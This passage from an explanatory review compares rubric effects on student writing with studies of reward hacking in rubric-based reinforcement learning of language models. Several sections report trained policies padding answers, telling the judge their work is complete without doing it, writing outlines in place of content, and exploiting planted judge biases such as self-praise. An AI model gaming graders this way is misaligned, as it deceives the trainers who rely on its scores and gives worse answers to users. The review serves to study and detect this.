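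Individual studies have found mixed results. Andrade, Du and Wang (2008) had elementary school pupils study a model text, generate criteria from it and use a rubric to assess their first drafts. The comparison group also listed criteria and reviewed drafts, but without the model or the rubric. The first group scored higher, both in total and on the rubric's individual criteria. These gains show that pupils learned to meet the criteria, but they do not show whether readers who had never seen the rubric would have preferred their writing.

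*College Students' Use of a Writing Rubric* compared rubrics with an open-ended form of self-assessment for drafts of a five-page paper. Assessors found no difference in the quality of the final drafts, but students with a long rubric reported more productive self-assessment than those with the open-ended form.

Some evidence extends beyond the scored essay. Andrade (2009) describes a study of sixth-graders by Cohen and colleagues (2002), in which groups who knew the criteria for their essays had better discussions and produced better group work than groups who didn't. The researchers' analysis suggested that knowing the criteria improved essay scores indirectly, through the group work and the students' assessment of it. The better discussions are hard to explain if students were only trying to collect points on the essay.

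### Explanations, specificity and stakes

*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) examined why the effects vary so much by comparing 15 of the better studies from the meta-analysis, whose effects ranged from −0.25 to 1.62. In the more successful studies, someone usually explained what the criteria meant and how to use them, and students revised their work after receiving feedback or assessing themselves.

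Two studies of online discussion forums illustrate the difference between giving students a rubric and teaching them to use it. In one, the instructors only posted a link to the rubric, and the four effects were between −0.18 and 0.12. In the other, students received an explanation, guidance on using the rubric and feedback, and the effects were 0.44 and 0.70. (One passage in the review swaps the two studies' labels, but its tables are consistent with this reading.) The largest effects, from 0.92 to 1.62, came from a study in which teachers showed high-school students how to use rubrics and sample texts to revise a draft.

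But explanation and revision are not enough. Three of the six less successful studies also explained the rubric, taught students how to use it, gave feedback and allowed revision. The successful studies often added sample texts or other help, so the rubric may account for only part of their effects. Andrade and Du summarise earlier work by Andrade, in which handing out and explaining a rubric was associated with higher scores on only one of three essays.

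The content of the criteria may explain some of the failures. In one of the less successful studies, fourth-graders had to say whether sugar dissolves faster in water as cubes or as loose crystals. The rubric required science words, several details, all the required parts, and an answer that made sense. Assessors marked the answers against the same criteria, which should have favoured the pupils who had seen them, yet the effects were −0.07 and −0.05. Jonsson and colleagues point out that the rubric offered no help with the science. Pupils could not learn from it which details to include.

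Criteria can also be too specific. For the hospital argument, "states that the policy leaves near-misses to the medical team" would give away the answer, while "mentions the policy" would reward a passing reference. "Explains how the policy applies to an error that never reached the patient" requires the student to do some reasoning, and a similar criterion would work for other cases. Jonsson and colleagues recommend intermediate criteria like this one, which apply to several tasks that draw on the same skills.

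Students may still treat a good criterion as an instruction to follow. In *Student Perspectives on Rubric-Referenced Assessment* (Andrade and Du, 2005), 14 undergraduates said in focus groups that rubrics helped them focus their efforts and produce better work. But most tended not to read the whole rubric, and some may have seen it as a way to satisfy a particular teacher. Sadler would instead have students judge many examples as wholes and only then explain their judgements, so that they learn what the words in the criteria refer to. Successful rubric studies that used sample texts did something similar, so Sadler and supporters of rubrics disagree less about teaching than about grading.

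The role of stakes is the least certain. The complaints about compliance come mainly from qualifications and state tests, where students, teachers or schools had much to gain from higher scores, while the positive results come mostly from teaching experiments. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, since a stronger reward for what is measured draws more effort away from what isn't. But the two settings also differ in time, teaching and opportunities to revise. An experiment could test the effect of stakes by giving every student the same well-explained rubric, telling a random half that the scores will count towards their final grade, and having readers who have never seen the rubric judge the work.

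## How AI models exploit rubrics during training

Most experiments on rubric exploitation reward a whole response for meeting a list of criteria, so they are only indirect evidence about step rewards. Many of their findings should still apply, because judging whether a single step weighs a patient's interests is much like judging whether a whole answer does, and a policy can exploit a judge's mistakes in either case. Like rubrics, instructions for grading steps can also leave out important qualities.

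The main difference is that a step reward gives the extra credit only to the sentence that fools the judge, so training should reinforce the trick faster. But a step grader has no list of items to look for, so the policy gains less by adding them, unless the trainer sums the step scores.

Policies that exploit a rubric resemble students who write only to satisfy one, but researchers can save a policy's answers throughout training and see when the exploitation begins.

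### Credit the judge should not give

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in applying a rubric from errors in the rubric itself. The team at the AI data company Scale AI trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Every prompt had its own weighted rubric. The rewards came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to answers from different points in training, but the team did not use its scores as rewards.

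After every 25 updates to the policy, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

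Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

At the start of training, about 36% of the weak judge's credits were wrong, even though it agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. The untrained model met only about 25 of every 100 criteria. The judge missed about 7 of these and wrongly credited about 10 others, so 10 of its 28 credits were wrong. When answers fail most criteria, a judge can reach high agreement just by recognising obvious failures.

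The exploitation rate is a share, so it can rise just because real improvements run out. In these runs, though, the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which the policy had not trained on, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 updates, then slipped to 0.277 by update 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

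The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for matching the experts' verdicts, compared with 80 for the strong judge and 75 to 76 for the weak judge. An expert might therefore have given some of the credits that the panel rejected.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic instead of the specific claim.

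A judge could make all three mistakes when grading the hospital argument. It might give full credit for explaining how the policy applies to near-misses when the answer only quotes the policy. It might infer from the recommendation that the answer had weighed the patient's worry. Or it might accept "the hospital has a disclosure policy" as a statement of what the policy says. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes. Better judges may therefore make fewer of these mistakes without eliminating any type.

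### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, their average ratings from 1 to 7 were:

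| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of a fault. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met, by weight, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average response length grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

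Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. A rubric for the hospital argument would probably give credit for mentioning the policy, the worry and the patient's trust, but it might well have no criterion against adding three paragraphs on the history of medical errors.

The comparison without rubrics still relies on judge models, whose instructions made long answers likely to lose. The judges were told to score factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two mistakes and a 1 for five or more, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. On a given prompt, the policy's answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The trained policy may have made more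 mistakes mainly because it made more claims. That can still be harmful in medical advice, but it isn't evidence that the policy became less knowledgeable.

The evidence for the cause is also correlational, because no run used a rubric with a different balance of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria have 76% of the weight. But the policy had trained on the original rubrics in both cases, and the judges saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics could not have affected their ratings. The ratings must have fallen less for another reason, perhaps because the answers to these prompts grew less.

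Quality fell less when the training judge was stronger. When GPT-5.4 rated overall quality without a rubric, scores in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge giving the rewards and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these drops could be partly due to chance.

### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

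Some models learn to write answers that include claims, aimed at the judge, that the work has been done. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Meta found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways of preparing small models for training on rubric scores. In the first, the small model imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and had instructions to maximise its score. In the second, the small model wrote its own answers and learned at each word from the probabilities that the larger model, which could see the rubric, gave to possible next words. Both versions then trained with rewards from the judge Qwen3-32B.

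After 600 training updates on science prompts, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers for statements that the answer was correct or satisfied the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second's. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The first version gave no derivation, only claims that the derivation was complete and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The second version supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

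Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. This time the judge could not give credit for such claims alone and had to quote the text that met each content criterion. The regrading lowered the first version's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and a further check of the quotations lowered it to 0.404.

Regrading lowered the second version's score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. This is weak evidence that its answers were sound, because the team regraded only the flagged answers. Those made up 1.7% of the total, so the average could not have fallen by more than 0.017.

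In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a separate set of science prompts with similar precautions. The two methods' scores were much closer there, at 0.682 and 0.735 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 and 0.829 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The policies in that comparison may have made fewer empty claims, or GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, may have missed many such claims.

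In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy still learned to exploit the rubric by writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and it received 30 out of 30 points. By update 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

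Empty claims also weaken training by making scores uniform. At update 600 in the first run, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the rubric provided no training signal favouring a real derivation over a claim that one was present. More generally, rewarding or penalising statements in a model's reasoning can change those statements without changing the model's behaviour.

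### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or exactly when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the planted feature is present, otherwise 0)

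The feature was either particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and giving health advice. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The number of updates before this became clear was:

| Planted preference | Instruction following | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
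| Blessings | Not exploited | 68 |
| Set format | 301 | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The delay depended partly on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 updates with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on one task and 0.57 on the other, so successful answers contained self-praise less often. For the three biases that the policy exploited earliest, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09. Ordinary training makes good answers and their accompanying surface features more likely, so the policy soon produces those features often enough for the bonus to reinforce them. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests monitoring features that usually accompany good work, such as tidy headings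 or a confident summary.

Exploitation also harmed performance. On a test of following instructions, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 to 27.3 after exploiting one. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, while those that exploited one scored 36.1 to 44.4. The policy that learned to praise itself scored lowest on both tests.

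The team also tried to detect exploitation from training logs that contained only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores. Two monitors that looked at each point in training separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones found all six, although its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 updates on average. Comparing answers can help because a stock phrase that looks harmless in one answer can be an obvious sign of exploitation when it appears in hundreds.

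CHERRL's planted bonuses are simpler than most real biases, because each depends only on whether a feature is present and always adds the same amount to the score. The "ordinary" score also comes from a judge model, which has its own biases.

### Making criteria count together

One remedy is to change how the rubric combines criteria, so that meeting easy ones makes up less for failing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in several ways and scoring each resulting model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria written for each example, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

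| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on summed criteria wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Limiting answer length hardly helped. Requiring answers to meet all the criteria in a group recovered about a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. The full method also rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

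In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score on the original list of criteria worked about as well as the full method. The advantage there may therefore come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from all-or-nothing scoring. But in science, neither the overall score nor simple grouping recovered more than 3.2 points, while the full method recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, adding up the criterion scores raised appropriateness by 16 points, so summing isn't always harmful.

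None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, without any rubric reward, gave the highest score, 66.3. The full method regroups each rubric once before training, but the study did not measure whether judging the new groups takes more resources. All-or-nothing scoring can also give the model too little to learn from. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single requirement, all the answers within a group received the same reward in about two-thirds of the groups.

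The study also tested what each reward would pay for before any training took place. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Criteria added up | All-or-nothing groups | Rewritten groups with failure conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
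| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When a rubric adds up points for separate criteria, an answer could lose its key advice, name one more item and score higher than before. Trainers could easily run the same check on a step grader by replacing step 4 of the hospital argument with "I have carefully weighed the patient's interests" and seeing whether the score falls. If it doesn't, a policy trained with that grader will probably learn to make the same substitution.

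### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can more easily exploit a criterion that earns a reward at every update. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores a random part of each rubric when calculating the reward. The selection changes from update to update, but within each update all the answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

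The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 updates, the researchers also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to prompts from other datasets with the full rubrics. Its scores for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Criteria omitted | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
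| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The late averages cover updates 400 to 600. Omitting criteria hardly changed the best scores but reduced the later decline, by up to 7 points in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria omitted, compared with 21.5 points with none omitted. The gains were smaller or absent in some runs with smaller models, and each setting had only one run.

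The method needs no extra judge calls, because the judge still grades all the criteria and the program ignores some of the verdicts. But omitting too many is harmful. At a 60% omission rate, the late medical average was half a point lower than with no omission.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. Suppose three criteria all reward clear organisation, and each is independently omitted half the time. All three are omitted together in only one update in eight, so clear organisation still earns reward in the other seven. Omitting similar criteria as a block removes all three in half of updates. Yang and colleagues found that this further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size they tested.

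Randomly omitting criteria can only spread the training pressure across the criteria already in the rubric. If the rubric has no criterion against padding or false claims, no random selection from it will include one.

### Repairing, checking and updating criteria

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead describe a way to find missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and a fourth reviews the revision. For example, if a rubric asked only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. The revised rubric would also check where the answer places Paris.

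The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repair raised the share of pairs that the rubrics ranked correctly from 70.1% to 77.1%, while the best rival method reached 74.0%. The number of criteria hardly grew. When a model described possible defects without writing a defective answer, accuracy reached only 71.7%, so concrete examples seem to help.

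Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is only indirect evidence that they exploited the rubrics less, because the study did not track whether rubric scores and quality diverged during training. Repairing a rubric takes up to seven rounds of model calls, and the repair can make the rubric worse if the quality judge wrongly reports a defect.

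When a criterion has a definite answer, a program can check it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a position in the image, and a program compares it with the reference. The language model can't see the reference, because it might copy the right value from there when the response doesn't contain it. A judge model grades the remaining criteria. If the response clearly fails an essential criterion, the whole reward is zero.

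The method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points across three training datasets, compared with rewarding only the final answer. This comparison tests the method as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the program checks. The tasks also have reference answers, which someone has to supply. In the hospital argument, a program could compare the stated dose with the pharmacy record and perhaps check a quotation from the policy, but it could not assess step 4.

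Trainers can also update the criteria during training as the policy finds new shortcuts. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a method that derives new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. They did not test updating, but they list it among the next steps for research. For each update, someone has to judge what has gone wrong and whether the new criterion is fair. Changing the criteria also makes rubric scores from different dates hard to compare, so a trainer would need to keep one fixed rubric for measuring progress.

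### A holistic judgement kept out of training

These studies suggest a practical test for surface conformity, where answers have the features a rubric names but lack the quality those features stand for. The trainer sets aside some prompts and regularly saves the policy's answers to them during training. Judges who haven't seen the rubric compare each saved answer with the untrained model's answer to the same prompt, in both orders, and choose the better one overall. The trainer never uses their verdicts as rewards. If the rubric score keeps rising while the judges increasingly prefer the untrained model's answers, the policy is probably learning to satisfy the rubric without improving.

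A further judgement can help to locate the fault. If a stronger judge also applies the rubric to the saved answers, the three measures point to different problems:

| Training judge with rubric | Stronger judge with rubric | Holistic judges without rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | No sign of exploitation |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The training judge gives credit too easily |
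| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric omits or underweights something |

The trainer can stop when the holistic verdicts are best, or go back to the model from that point. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment on science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 with the ordinary rubric reward and averaged 50.4 late in training. Stopping near the peak would have prevented a loss of about 17 points, whereas random omission prevented a loss of 7. The peak is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, and that judge used the rubrics. The comparison still shows how much a trainer can gain by stopping at the right time.

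The main weakness of the test is that holistic judges can be wrong as well. A fixed preference does little harm, since it affects early and late answers alike. But a judge that dislikes long answers will report a decline whenever answers grow, even if they improve. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared untrained policies with ones trained on added-up criteria, without seeing a rubric. They preferred the untrained policy at these rates:

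| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In science, training would have looked like a clear success to a trainer using only the first judge and a clear failure to one using only the second. Using judges from several model families exposes such conflicts, but settling them requires people with relevant expertise, at least on a sample. Comparing answers of similar length would also show whether length alone explains the result.

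Judge models can also share the biases that the policy has exploited. After training on instruction following in CHERRL, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares whole answers. The policy trained without a planted bias followed instructions much better but scored 8.5, so a test of this kind with that judge would not have revealed the damage.

Detecting a small change in judges' preferences takes many prompts. If judges compare two models' answers to 300 prompts and prefer each model half the time, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. A single fall of three points is therefore weak evidence of a real decline, while a steady fall over several checks is more convincing. A trainer who chooses among many runs using the same prompts and judges will also gradually select policies that happen to please those judges, so it is sensible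 to save a fresh set for the final decision.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how probable those answers would be if the policy had seen only the prompt:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end. A trainer can therefore use the gap to judge when a weak judge has stopped being useful. But a trainer can't use it to detect an incomplete rubric, because its target is the answer the policy writes when it follows that rubric.

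In step-level training, the held-out judges should read the complete argument, because a policy could raise every step score while making the whole argument worse. If the judges prefer the older version, the trainer can swap one step at a time between the two versions and ask them to compare again. In the hospital argument, putting the old step 4 into the new version would show whether the policy had become worse at weighing the patient's interests or only better at sounding as if it had weighed them. The swap works only if the surrounding steps still fit, and the judges still have to decide which version weighs those interests better.
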